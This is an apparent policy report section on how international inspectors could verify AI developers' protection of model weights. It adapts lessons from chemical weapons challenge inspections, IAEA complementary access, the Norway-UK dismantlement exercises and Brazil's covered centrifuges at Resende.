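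Some of the chemical rules have useful equivalents. The boundary of a chemical inspection may not cut through a security enclosure. The equivalent would be that no machine outside the boundary can control one inside it. Any alternative boundary the host proposes should again contain everything in the original request. But the 10-metre distance rule has no useful equivalent between two networks, and a host could more easily dilute the inspection by enlarging the site. It could offer to include every computer it owns, then move an undeclared copy of the weights from one part of the site to another without crossing the boundary.

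Drawing the boundary also gives away secrets before the inspection begins. The finished diagram would list every access route, including any forgotten test server, and the negotiation could also reveal secrets. Suppose the challenger asks to inspect two data centres, and the host proposes an alternative boundary that adds a rented cluster in another country. The challenger then knows of another place where the weights may be, even if the inspection never takes place.

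The challenger would probably need to have spied on a computer network to specify a precise boundary around part of it, because satellites cannot see networks. A detailed request would therefore reveal what its spies had found.

Defining the boundary by function would avoid much of this. The agreement could state, in the same words for every developer, that the site consists of all systems that do any of the following:

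- store the weights or run the model
- copy or move the weights
- approve access to the weights or change who has it
- install software on any of these systems
- carry data out of them

The host would declare how many systems and accounts perform each function and which security controls apply to them, but not their addresses, names or connections. The example developer could declare its 20,000 machines and 400 accounts without disclosing which buildings the machines are in. A challenger could then ask to inspect "the systems that store and run this model" without revealing any intelligence. Since the definition would already be settled, the agreement could also use the Convention's 27-hour timetable for declared sites, which would leave the host less time to prepare.

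A functional declaration is hard to check for omissions. If the host leaves out a backup server, the declaration still looks complete. Inspectors could try to reach the weights from systems that the host had placed outside the boundary, or compare the declared machines with purchase records. They could also trace the cables leaving each building. Part X gives chemical inspectors a similar right to go to any part of the perimeter, under escort, and check that nothing is leaving. All these checks would reveal some of what the functional declaration was meant to hide.

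Inspectors would also need to know that they were looking at the right machines. Chemical inspectors may use location-finding equipment to confirm that the host has brought them to the site named in the request. According to the OPCW, states refused satellite positioning receivers more often than any other equipment in routine inspections, but they always offered another way to confirm the location. An inspector at a computer terminal has a harder task, because the machines listed on the screen could be a well-protected set that the host prepared for the visit. Inspectors could send the model a question through the service that customers normally use and see whether it arrives at one of the listed machines. This would be only a partial check, because a host that expected it could route the question to one of those machines.

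Renting machines abroad also raises a legal difficulty. The Convention allows challenge inspections in any place under a member's jurisdiction or control, even outside its territory. Asada explains that if the place is in a country that has not joined, the inspected state must take all necessary measures to get the inspectors in, but if it fails, it only has to show that it tried. A developer could therefore keep weights in such a country, beyond the inspectors' reach, without its government breaking the rules. An AI agreement could prevent this by allowing developers to keep weights only where the machines' owner and the local government have accepted inspection in advance.

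### Watching the exits

The host could remove evidence while the inspectors wait for access, so the Convention requires exit monitoring. From hour 12 at the latest, the host must record all vehicles leaving the requested perimeter, for example in traffic logs or on video. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter, and they may also inspect departing vehicles under managed access.

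Few experts trust the host's monitoring. Asada calls it "utterly meaningless" if the state intends to hide a violation, and Tucker reports that the OPCW gave it no credibility. The inspectors' own monitoring also has a large gap, because paragraph 30 exempts people and personal cars leaving the site. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tanker trucks and large trucks carrying drums. The workshop concluded that, at least in theory, a host could remove incriminating documents in personal cars.

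This gap matters less for chemical weapons than it would for model weights, because a reaction vessel is hard to fit in a family car. An employee could carry the example developer's 2 terabytes of weights past the inspectors on a disk in a coat pocket. Searching everyone who leaves might find the disk, but staff would resent the searches, which would be pointless if someone could also send the weights out over the network.

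Under the chemical weapons inspection timetable, 24 hours can pass between the notice and when the host must start keeping records. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send out one copy of the model's weights in about 27 minutes, or 54 copies in those 24 hours. Another 24 hours can pass before the inspectors begin their own monitoring.

A strict limit on outgoing data would make a great difference. At 1 megabit a second, the amount that could leave during an 84-hour inspection is

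1,000,000 bits × 302,400 seconds ÷ 8 = 37.8 gigabytes,

or about 1.9 per cent of the weights. Over the full eight and a half days from notice to departure it would be 92 gigabytes, or 4.6 per cent, and a complete copy would take 185 days. If inspectors could confirm that this limit had applied to every exit since the host received notice, they could be confident that no complete copy had left through the network in that time.

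Even if outgoing traffic were limited to 1 megabit a second, an incriminating email or a list of passwords would get out in less than a second. The limit also could not apply to customers' traffic. If the answers to customers came to 200 gigabytes a day, they would need more than 18 megabits a second, so the limit would shut down most of the service. Part X does not allow exit monitoring to "unreasonably hamper or delay" a site's normal operation, and a developer would expect the same protection.

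If the inspectors exempted customer traffic, as the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts personal cars, 700 gigabytes could leave the site unexamined in 84 hours. That is 35 per cent of the model's weights, or 70 per cent if a thief compressed them to half their size. The inspectors would at least have to measure the volume of this traffic.

Exit monitoring would not detect an undeclared copy of the weights if the host never moved it across the boundary during the inspection. The host could have kept the copy outside the boundary from the start, or could delete it when the notice arrived.

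### Security for the week of the inspection

Security controls are another problem because the host can change them without moving anything. With five days' notice, a developer could lower its limit on outgoing data and start requiring two people to approve access, and each change might take minutes or hours. With automatic tools, it could install approved software on 20,000 machines in those 120 hours, at a rate of 167 an hour. It could not properly vet 400 people in that time, but it could suspend the accounts of anyone it had not vetted and restore them the following week.

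The inspectors would then see a secure company and report accurately what they saw, but the host could reverse every change after they left. The procedure takes 204 hours from notice to departure, or 2.3 per cent of a year, so a developer that expected one inspection a year could neglect its security the rest of the time.

The workshop's fictional host similarly tells all its workers to stay at home during the inspection, and presents this as a way to let the inspectors move around more freely. If an AI developer did this, little data would leave its network whether or not the limit worked. There would also be no engineers making urgent requests for access, which is when a two-person rule is most likely to break down.

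For chemical weapons, the usual reply is that a host cannot clean up in five days. Asada quotes an arms control expert who argues that modern equipment would find traces of an agent in the vessels where a state had made it, even after extensive cleaning. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. An old security setting leaves no such trace unless something has recorded it.

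Shorter notice would help a little. The IAEA can give as little as two hours' notice for some visits, and a developer could not install new software on all its machines in that time. But it could still change a limit on outgoing data before the inspectors got through the gate.

Records would help more, because they would let inspectors look at the months before the notice. According to Tucker, British officials who ran trial challenge inspections advised inspectors to use audit trails to work out what was happening at a site. Workshop participants wanted teams to include people who could compare production records with overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a log with a dated entry for every change to a security control.

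An ordinary log would not be enough, because the host could edit it during the five days. A tamper-evident log makes later editing detectable. Each time the system adds an entry, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the new entry and the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

Here H is a public formula that anyone can apply but that is impractical to reverse. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. The host regularly sends the latest hash to the inspectorate, which stores it. During an inspection, the team recalculates the hashes from the log and compares them with the stored ones. A mismatch shows that someone has changed the record.

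The stored hashes would reveal almost nothing. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so hourly hashes would total about 280 kilobytes a year. Each entry should include a random number, because otherwise someone could guess an entry's contents and use the hash to confirm the guess. The host also has to send the hashes often. If it sent them weekly, it might be able to rewrite everything since the notice arrived, but with hourly hashes it could rewrite at most the last hour.

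These logs would make temporary compliance much harder to hide. Inspectors would see an entry if a developer had tightened its limit on the day it received notice, and the next team would see one if the developer had loosened the limit after the inspection. If the developer stopped sending hashes, the inspectorate would know within an hour or so.

The hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the system made it. A host could falsify the log from the beginning or leave some machines out of it. It would have to keep this up every day for months, without knowing whether an inspection would come, and keep the false log consistent with its other records. This is much harder than behaving well for a week, but a government that had planned to cheat from the start might manage it. The method would also be useless at a developer that had not begun logging before the challenge, so it would not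 suit surprise inspections of undeclared sites.

Inspectors would need skills that the OPCW lacked at the time of the workshop. Tucker notes that the organisation did not recruit experts in forensic computing. It had even excluded digital cameras from its approved equipment because digital images were too easy to manipulate.

A complete log, with an entry for every use of the weights, would also disclose which machines hold them, when the developer moves them, who approves access and what hours those people work. A sudden increase in activity might show that a new model was almost ready. Records of failures would be especially useful to a thief. For example, a thief who learned that engineers had bypassed the two-person rule on three Sunday nights in a row could plan the theft for a Sunday night.

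To detect temporary compliance, inspectors only need to know when the host changed the limit on outgoing data, the approval rule, the list of approved software or the number of active accounts. The host could record these changes in a separate log, with codes in place of the names of people and machines. Inspectors could then see how often, and for how long, each control had been weaker than the developer claimed. To check whether anyone had made an undeclared copy of the weights, they would also need the more sensitive record of copying.

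## Escorted routes and closed areas

Inspectors can learn from a log when a developer changed a security control, but they have to enter the site to test the control or confirm that the machines in the log exist. The host can limit what they learn there by choosing their route, escorting them and keeping other rooms closed. IAEA inspectors have worked under such rules since the late 1990s, and in 2009 two governments rehearsed a stricter version at a mock weapons laboratory.

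### Complementary access

The IAEA decides when to ask for complementary access, so no government has to accuse another of cheating. The Additional Protocol sets out why inspectors may visit each kind of place and what they may do there. The table summarises Articles 4 to 6, as described in Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) and the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

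| Place | Reason for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Mines and other declared places with nuclear material | The same | Look around, count items, take samples and measurements, examine records of the material |
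| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Declared research and manufacturing places without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other place the IAEA names | The same | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the question open |

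Nuclear inspectors visiting a site that the state has not declared can start by taking environmental samples, such as soil, water or surface smears, which a laboratory tests for traces of nuclear material. An AI agreement would have no equivalent to this mild first step, because model weights leave no traces on surfaces for inspectors to collect. A visit to an undeclared AI site would have to start with something more intrusive.

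If a state cannot give the IAEA access to a place in the last two rows of the table, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The IAEA must normally let the state explain a discrepancy before asking to visit.

The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Some states had wanted 24 hours in every case, partly because the inspectors' escorts might not have access to a building that holds no nuclear material. The IAEA's staff replied that in field trials inspectors had reached the place they asked for within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. State representatives may accompany the inspectors everywhere if they don't delay or impede them.

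Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". This would be a poor rule for security reviews, which would be meant to check the same controls at each developer at regular intervals. An AI agreement could borrow the short notice and the escorts but would need a different rule on how often inspectors may visit.

### Why states wanted Article 7

The IAEA's first draft of the protocol had no article on managed access. Existing agreements already allowed some restrictions. For example, a state could ask the IAEA to treat a commercially sensitive process step as a separate unit when accounting for nuclear material. The second draft added an article on managed access because the protocol would open far more places and information to inspectors. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, hardly anyone opposed the idea, and the negotiators mainly argued about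 which secrets a state could invoke.

The draft mentioned safety and commercial secrets. Belgium asked to add physical protection, and Germany wanted to cover knowledge that could help others build weapons, such as the design of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Germany also noted that some site maps must not be taken off the premises. Australia argued that states in tense regions may need stricter guards and barriers than others, and that it is in everyone's interest for as few people as possible to see the details when an inspector does not need to know them.

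The negotiators accepted these grounds but rejected broader ones. Germany had proposed including "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. The United States warned against subjecting everything to managed access. A proposal to protect national security interests also failed, although the United States later obtained the right to do so in its own protocol.

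Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that, under the final text, the state decides which information is sensitive and the IAEA decides which activities are necessary for "credible assurance" that nothing is undeclared. Greece wanted the article to say this explicitly, but the chairman thought that was unnecessary because the negotiators already agreed. On paper, this puts IAEA inspectors in a stronger position than chemical inspectors, whose host only has to make every reasonable effort to settle their concern.

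A security review could divide decisions in the same way. A developer could declare its network diagram sensitive, and the inspectorate could insist on knowing how many exits the network has. The two sides would then have to find a way to establish the number without using the diagram.

The governments of leading AI developers would probably not let an inspectorate decide what is necessary. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*, a factsheet last updated in October 2024, counts 143 protocols in force, but those of Russia and China give inspectors no physical access to any facility. The British and French protocols apply only where an activity has links to states without nuclear weapons. Experience with complementary access therefore comes mostly from countries that had already given up nuclear weapons, and is weak evidence of how China or the United States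 would treat inspectors at a site it considered vital.

### Who decides on the day

Article 7 leaves open who responds when an inspector asks to go through a particular door. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008) settles this for most commercial sites in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, sends the site a written notice. If the owner does not consent within four hours, the bureau applies for a warrant. When the inspectors arrive, the site may brief them for up to an hour and propose a plan for the visit.

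The leader of the US government's host team decides whether each request to enter an area, examine an item or record something is consistent with the protocol. The leader consults the company before agreeing to what inspectors may look at, but neither the company nor the IAEA decides. The host team also carries out the managed access measures. If these keep inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to achieve them.

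Besides the national security exclusion, the rules require government authorisation before inspectors see military technology under export control. Several kinds of record, including financial, pricing, patent and personnel data and most research data, stay closed unless the team leader decides that inspectors need them. Inspectors may not remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent. The team may not include staff of the federal environmental or workplace safety agencies, presumably so that a company need not fear that admitting the IAEA will lead to a fine.

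In practice, the American official decides what happens in the building, regardless of what the negotiators understood in 1997. The IAEA can respond afterwards by declining to say that it has the assurance it needs. Inspectors at an AI developer would probably have to accept the same arrangement, since no government is likely to let foreigners overrule its officials in a room that holds valuable secrets.

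At an AI developer, most of these records could stay closed without weakening a security review. But the rule on personnel data would also close the vetting records, so inspectors could not check the claim about staff unless the team leader made an exception. An AI agreement would have to specify in advance which facts about staff inspectors may see.

The American rules also let the government negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA that sets out the managed access procedures for a particular site before any visit. During the negotiations, South Africa had objected that a state could hardly keep restrictions up to date for every building. That is less of a problem for a few large AI developers, which would probably rather agree on a route in advance than argue about each door.

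### The exercise in Norway

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) give the most detailed account of escorted access. In June 2009 the two countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, held an exercise to study how foreign inspectors might watch a government dismantle a nuclear bomb. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that works on verification, took part as an independent observer.

The planners wrote a fictional treaty between the Kingdom of Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and the Republic of Luvania, which had none. Torland declared it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania, the reverse of their real positions. The swap reduced the risk of passing on weapon secrets and let each side see the problem from the other's point of view. A radioactive cobalt source stood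 in for the plutonium.

British inspectors had first visited the site in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on what they would be allowed to do. When they returned in June, they worked from an inspector station in a low-security area, where they could negotiate, read documents, write their report and use their own equipment. The two teams met there each morning to go through the day's plan.

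The inspectors passed a control point to reach the dismantling area. They had sent short CVs before the visit for a background check, and the hosts compared these with proof of identity at every crossing. The inspectors handed over items such as phones and watches, and the hosts searched the inspectors with a metal detector. The inspectors were then supposed to change into clothes provided by Torland. The players agreed to treat the background checks and the change of clothes as done, without carrying them out.

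Inside, escorts and guards kept the inspectors to agreed activities, and markings showed where they could not go. The hosts supplied all the equipment, and their staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors supervised. The inspectors could take notes only with the hosts' pens, in numbered notepads that the hosts handed out at the entrance, collected at the exit and checked for sensitive information. The two sides jointly held the measurement data until Torland released it to the inspector station.

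The process took several days. At agreed stages, the hosts presented the bomb or its core in a sealed container, and a jointly built device showed a green light if the expected radiation was present. The inspectors also searched the rooms with radiation monitors before and after the work. At the end, the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the whole process without a break, and Torland reported that it had protected its secrets throughout.

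During the exercise, Torland did not have enough staff to escort the inspectors and help with the technical work at the same time, and some of its staff were unsure which job they had. At times there were more inspectors than hosts, which gave some inspectors the chance to take measurements unsupervised. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest having some staff only escort while others handle the equipment. They add that if a room can hold only a few people, more escorts mean fewer inspectors and slower work.

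After the first visit, both teams believed they had settled most questions, but they still had to negotiate over site drawings, serial numbers and photographs of inspectors at work. Luvania kept asking for more than the original agreement allowed, and Torland gradually became less accommodating. A developer that agrees on a route in advance should expect similar requests once inspectors are inside.

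The hosts also found that individually harmless pieces of information could become sensitive when combined. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has them all and can consider them together.

The reported confidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. The two governments could not measure it, and they said both teams felt it despite obvious weaknesses in the technology and the security arrangements. Norway had no real bomb to protect, and the British inspectors called its cooperation exemplary. Nobody checked whether Torland had tampered with the equipment it supplied, and none of the measures could prove that the object was an Odin bomb. The inspectors could follow a container from room to room, but they largely had to trust Torland about what was in it when they started. Inspectors at an AI developer could similarly follow a procedure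 perfectly in a room whose machines do not hold the weights.

### A route through the example developer

No source describes a route for inspectors through an AI developer's site, so the design below is this report's own analysis. It uses the inspector station and control point from the exercise and keeps the developer's research space closed. Inspectors walk down one corridor to one machine room and one operator terminal. The room is assumed to hold 2,000 of the example developer's 20,000 machines, in 250 racks of eight.

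| Stop | Claims it supports | What inspectors could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector station, in an office outside the secure area | All five, but only on paper: logs, declared totals and vetting numbers | Who the host's experts are |
| Control point and corridor | None directly | Guard posts, cameras, makes of lock, times of shift changes |
| Machine room | Declared copies and approved software, by matching real machines with the declaration; limited outgoing data, if inspectors can see where the cables lead | Number of machines, suppliers, cooling, space for expansion |
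| Operator terminal | All five in part, including the number of accounts with access | Names of programs, speed of approvals, the operator's identity |

Inspectors learn almost nothing they need from the corridor, but they see things there that would help a burglar. The host should keep the walk as short as possible, perhaps by bringing inspectors through a side door with a temporary guard, and could schedule it to avoid the shift change. These changes would not weaken the evidence for the five claims.

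In the machine room, useful information is harder to separate from harmful information. Inspectors need to see real machines and read some serial numbers to check the declaration. But anyone who can see the racks can count them, and the labels on the equipment show who made it. A foreign intelligence service that knows the supplier could try to tamper with the next delivery.

A host might need seven people for a visit by four inspectors, two in the machine room and two at the terminal. Each inspector would have an escort, and the host would also provide a technician, an operator and someone to decide on new requests. These seven can't all be hired guards, because an outsider may not recognise what is sensitive. However, the inspectors can later identify any employee who takes part.

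**Combining harmless facts.** The developer has declared that it has 20,000 machines but not which buildings they are in. Suppose an inspector estimates that the machine room holds 2,000 machines and notices 20 identical cooling units on its roof, or 100 machines per unit. Satellite photographs show the same units on four of the developer's other buildings, in groups of 60, 50, 40 and 30. The inspector's government can then estimate where all the machines are:

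(20 + 60 + 50 + 40 + 30) × 100 = 20,000.

The result matches the declared total, which suggests that the estimate is right and that the other seven buildings contain offices or laboratories. The declared total, the size of one room and the satellite photographs would each have seemed harmless alone, but together they reveal what the declaration was supposed to hide.

Collecting all the requests before agreeing to any, as Norway and the United Kingdom suggest, would not have prevented this, because the photographs were not among the requests. The host also has to guess what the other government already knows. It could make the estimate less reliable by choosing a room in a building where the cooling serves several purposes. It could also refuse to declare the total, but then inspectors would have nothing to compare the machines with.

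Codes that replace names are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a log shows that "approver 7" approved a request at 10.42, and an inspector at the terminal saw an engineer with a name badge approve a request then. The inspector can now link every entry by approver 7 to her name, and may learn which nights she works. The host could prevent this by using a new code for the demonstration and keeping the approver in another room.

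### What a route leaves out

Closing the research space protects the developer's methods and unreleased products, but it may also hide copies of the weights. Researchers often need to run a model to study it. If their machines can read the weights, the inspection should cover those machines, and a route that avoids them leaves part of the first claim unchecked. The host can reasonably keep these rooms closed only if it can show, without opening them, that the machines cannot reach the weights, or if it gives inspectors another way to check the machines.

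Physical layout matters less at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. Inspectors could walk through all 12 buildings without learning whether a second person must approve access to the weights. But an inspector at the right terminal might see the names and connections of all 20,000 machines, so an escort who only watches where inspectors go would protect very little.

The existing lists of managed access measures are of little use for a security review, because they mainly let the host cover computers or log them off. The Code of Federal Regulations is closer to what a review would need. It lets inspectors examine records by "electronic remote access by computer" if the access goes through the host team. But inspectors at an AI developer would also have to test live systems.

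### Sessions at the host's terminal

The digital equivalent of an escorted route would be a session in which the host operates the terminal and runs only agreed commands. It could work as follows:

1. Before the visit, the two sides agree on a numbered list of commands. For each one, they write down what it does, what the screen should show and which details the host will replace with codes.
2. An employee of the developer sits at the keyboard, with an inspector alongside. The inspector chooses a command by its number and makes any choice it leaves open, such as which machine to question.
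3. The operator runs the command, and the inspector writes the result in a numbered notepad.
4. The host reads the notes before they go to the inspector station.

A short list of commands could cover much of what inspectors want to know. One would count the accounts with access to the weights. Another would try to read part of the weights with one approval and then with two. Others would try to make an unrecorded copy, send a test file out of the network, or have a machine report its software.

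This procedure would protect the host fairly well, because inspectors could not explore the system freely and would see only the agreed details. But they would depend on a display the host controls. The host could easily write a program that always prints "400 accounts", and could show "access denied" on the screen when no real system had denied access. Inspectors could ask to see the program behind each command, but they would have to view it on the same screen.

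The inspectors in Norway had a similar problem, because Torland supplied their seals and could have swapped them. They mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal and photographed the random pattern. Back at the inspector station, they compared photographs using their own software. Torland could not predict or easily copy the pattern, so the inspectors did not have to trust the seals completely.

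A random number could serve the same purpose as the glitter. Inspectors choose a long number and ask a machine's security chip to include it in a signed report on the software. The operator copies the report onto a disk, and inspectors check the signature on their own computer at the station. A fake display could not produce a valid signature without the chip's secret key, and an old report would contain the wrong number. If the chip is trustworthy, inspectors learn that some machine with that chip started up with the approved software that day.

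The inspectors would still need to know that the report came from the machine they had chosen, because the host could secretly pass the request to a better-protected machine elsewhere. To check, one inspector could stand in the machine room while another sat at the terminal. They could ask a technician to unplug the chosen machine's network cable, then request a second report. If a report still arrived, either another machine had sent it or the chosen machine had a hidden connection. The host would have to provide a line between the two rooms, since the inspectors would have given up their phones. A host could rig this test too, but it would have to rig every machine the inspectors might choose.

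For the limit on outgoing data, inspectors could measure the result outside the host's network. Suppose the developer says that it limits an exit to 1 megabit a second. The operator sends a file of 1 gigabyte, filled with random data from the inspectors, to a computer at the inspector station. At the claimed limit it should take

8,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits a second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the whole file arrives in ten minutes, the limit is not working, whatever the terminal shows. A slow transfer is weaker evidence, because the host knows which file is the test and could slow down that file alone.

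The two-person rule is the hardest of these controls to test in a session, because the system should refuse a request with only one approval, and a refusal produces no file that inspectors can time and no signature they can check. They could look for the attempt in the tamper-evident log, but a host that faked the refusal could also write a false entry, so it would make sense to check the software first. If a signed report shows that the machine holding the weights runs a program that both sides have examined, and that program refuses such requests, inspectors no longer have to rely on what the screen displays. The drawback for the host is that someone on the inspectors' side must have examined the program closely enough to find its flaws.

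If a host accepts 19 of 20 proposed commands and rejects the one that tests emergency access, inspectors will suspect a weakness there, and so will any intelligence service that reads their report. A standard list for all developers would avoid this, because no host could reject individual tests. But a host that had known the list for months would have time to prepare a convincing false answer to every command, so the inspectorate would have to change some of the tests between visits.

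## Covering rooms, screens and equipment

An escorted route keeps inspectors out of rooms they don't need to enter, but they may still see things they don't need to see, such as labels, cables and screens in a developer's machine room. The host can cover these, which the Chemical Weapons Convention calls shrouding. The inspectors then have to decide how far to trust that nothing important is behind the cover.

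### What the host owes for each cover

Part X, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a host that covers equipment, removes papers or logs off computers to try to show that these items are not involved in the suspected violation. The host could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the door.

These methods work well when inspectors are looking for something large and easy to recognise, such as a reaction vessel, but poorly for papers and computers, because inspectors cannot tell what files a computer holds by looking at its outside. Paragraph 50 also allows "other methods", and the obvious one for a file is an edited copy.

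Covers can also make inspectors suspicious. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that the OPCW inspects, a firm should use covers only when absolutely necessary. A firm that covers things routinely will raise doubts about its compliance and receive more requests for information. If it withholds records or gives too little access, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member of the Convention that the state is not complying. The firm may then face prosecution under British law.

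The guide deals mainly with routine inspections, of which the United Kingdom receives about ten a year, and describes unresolved cases as very rare. An AI agreement could copy this penalty to give developers a reason to cover as little as possible.

### The British practice inspections

Before the Convention existed, British officials began testing how to protect secrets during a challenge inspection. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that his ministry and the Foreign Office had completed six practice challenge inspections at government-owned facilities over two years (Hansard, 1990). They wanted to find out whether they could demonstrate compliance and still protect national security, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the negotiations in Geneva. Hamilton said no other country had started practical work on challenge inspections earlier.

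In July 1990, the United Kingdom gave the negotiators its analysis in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 25-page working paper numbered CD/1012. More trials followed. The archive list in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* includes a February 1991 report on two practice inspections that Britain held jointly with Germany, and a June 1991 paper, CD/1080, on practice inspections at civil chemical plants, where a host has to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones.

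At the 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited, John Walker of the Foreign Office summarised the lessons from government sites. The first was that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, as long as it prepares the site carefully and sets limits. Walker also advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no security concern, because this earned them credibility with the inspectors. Staff who did not know an answer should find out rather than guess. But when a facility seemed too eager to help, the inspectors felt that it was leading them and became suspicious.

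Walker's first lesson should encourage a government that thinks it could never let a foreigner into its most secret building. However, "some form of access" is a low standard that a glance through a doorway would meet. His advice also came from a government practising to host inspections, and a host may be satisfied with a visit that leaves the inspectors unsure. Tucker adds that the trials in various countries used teams of about ten people, whereas a large site could need many more.

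### Inspectors who saw too little

In December 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom ran a follow-up to their exercise at the mock weapons laboratory, to test how much secrecy inspectors can tolerate. Mykkeltveit (2012) describes the setup in *Semiannual Technical Summary*. This time the United Kingdom played the host, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The planners told the host team to put security first and to react to requests rather than anticipate them.

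Covers hid everything on the site that had no direct connection with the visit, as well as sensitive items inside the storage building. The inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and from the container with the mock bomb. Only one inspector could approach the container, to check the seals. They entered four at a time for at most 75 minutes, much of which they spent changing into protective clothing. The host refused to hand over maps because it considered the layout part of the site's physical security.

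Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2012 that the inspectors had completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. The inspectors had not fully explored the routes someone might use to remove nuclear material. They also found it hard to judge whether the seals would work, because they knew little about the container. In 2009, with a cooperative host, the inspectors had reported high confidence.

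The host changed several things at once in 2010, so the exercise can't show how much of the doubt came from the covers. But it suggests that if an AI developer treated the layout of its network as the host treated the layout of its site, inspectors might complete every test on their list and still not know whether they had tested the right things.

The 2009 exercise had already revealed a more specific problem with covers. Inspectors can seal a cover over an idle machine and check later that nobody has opened it, but Mykkeltveit points out that they can't seal one over tools that the staff need for the dismantling work. An unsealed cover could hide a radioactive source that falsifies a measurement, or a shielded container for carrying material away. Mykkeltveit says only that the problem needs further thought, and Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, also lists it among the lessons for inspectors.

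### The panels at Resende

Inspectors have accepted covers over working machines at a uranium enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The machines are centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, but the same type of machine can enrich uranium to either level. The IAEA therefore has to confirm that a plant makes only what the state has declared.

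In early 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges. Morrison writes in *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that panels hid both the rotors and their casings. Brazil said it was protecting its own design, in which electromagnetic bearings hold up the rotor, and claimed that its centrifuges were 25 per cent more efficient than existing ones. Squassoni and Fite write in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil reportedly also feared that two hours would not be enough time to hide the sensitive parts before inspectors arrived.

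The IAEA wanted full visual access to the centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*, the agency's spokesperson said that inspectors had to see them to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant. Brazil replied that inspectors could detect a diversion without seeing the machines.

By October the IAEA had stopped asking for unrestricted access. Three inspectors came on 19 October and saw the pipes and valves, but panels hid the other components. According to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), they were there partly to find out whether the restrictions would hinder their work. They returned in November, and the IAEA then accepted Brazil's proposal. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, was confident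 his staff could carry out "credible inspections" while Brazil kept its commercial secrets.

The terms are confidential, so outsiders rely on press reports and analysts. Morrison reports that Brazil agreed to smaller panels. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later sections. Both accounts describe additional checks at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the groups of centrifuges.

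Those checks could make up for much of what the panels hid, because centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium. Whatever enters must come out, either as enriched product or as depleted waste, apart from small amounts that stay in the equipment:

feed = product + waste

The same holds for the uranium-235 alone. Suppose that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, with 0.7 per cent uranium-235, enter a plant that makes product at 4 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent. The amount of product is

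1,000 × (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) = 108 kilograms,

and the other 892 kilograms are waste. If the operator secretly removed 10 kilograms of product, the inspectors could account for only 990 of the 1,000. If the plant enriched the uranium to 90 per cent, the same feed would yield only about 4.5 kilograms of product. Inspectors who weigh and sample the gas at both ends could notice either change without looking at a rotor.

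The calculation works only if uranium cannot enter or leave any other way. An operator could bring undeclared uranium in through one hidden pipe and take the product out through another, and the declared flows would still balance. Inspectors therefore have good reason to care more about seeing the pipes and valves than the bearings.

Critics did not think that this was enough. Morrison cites an article in *Science* which claimed that the plant could make enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* gives assumptions that lead to the same figure. It measures enrichment effort in separative work units, and assumes that the first group of centrifuges supplies 20,000 of them a year and that one bomb takes about 3,500:

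20,000 ÷ 3,500 = 5.7 bombs a year.

More than 2,000 of those 3,500 units go into enriching the uranium to 3.5 per cent, so a country with a stock of reactor fuel has already done over half the work for a bomb. This objection applies to any enrichment plant, with or without panels. Critics also objected to the secrecy itself. The *Science* article warned that Iran might demand the same concession. Some critics suspected that the panels hid foreign technology, perhaps from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Brazil denied this.

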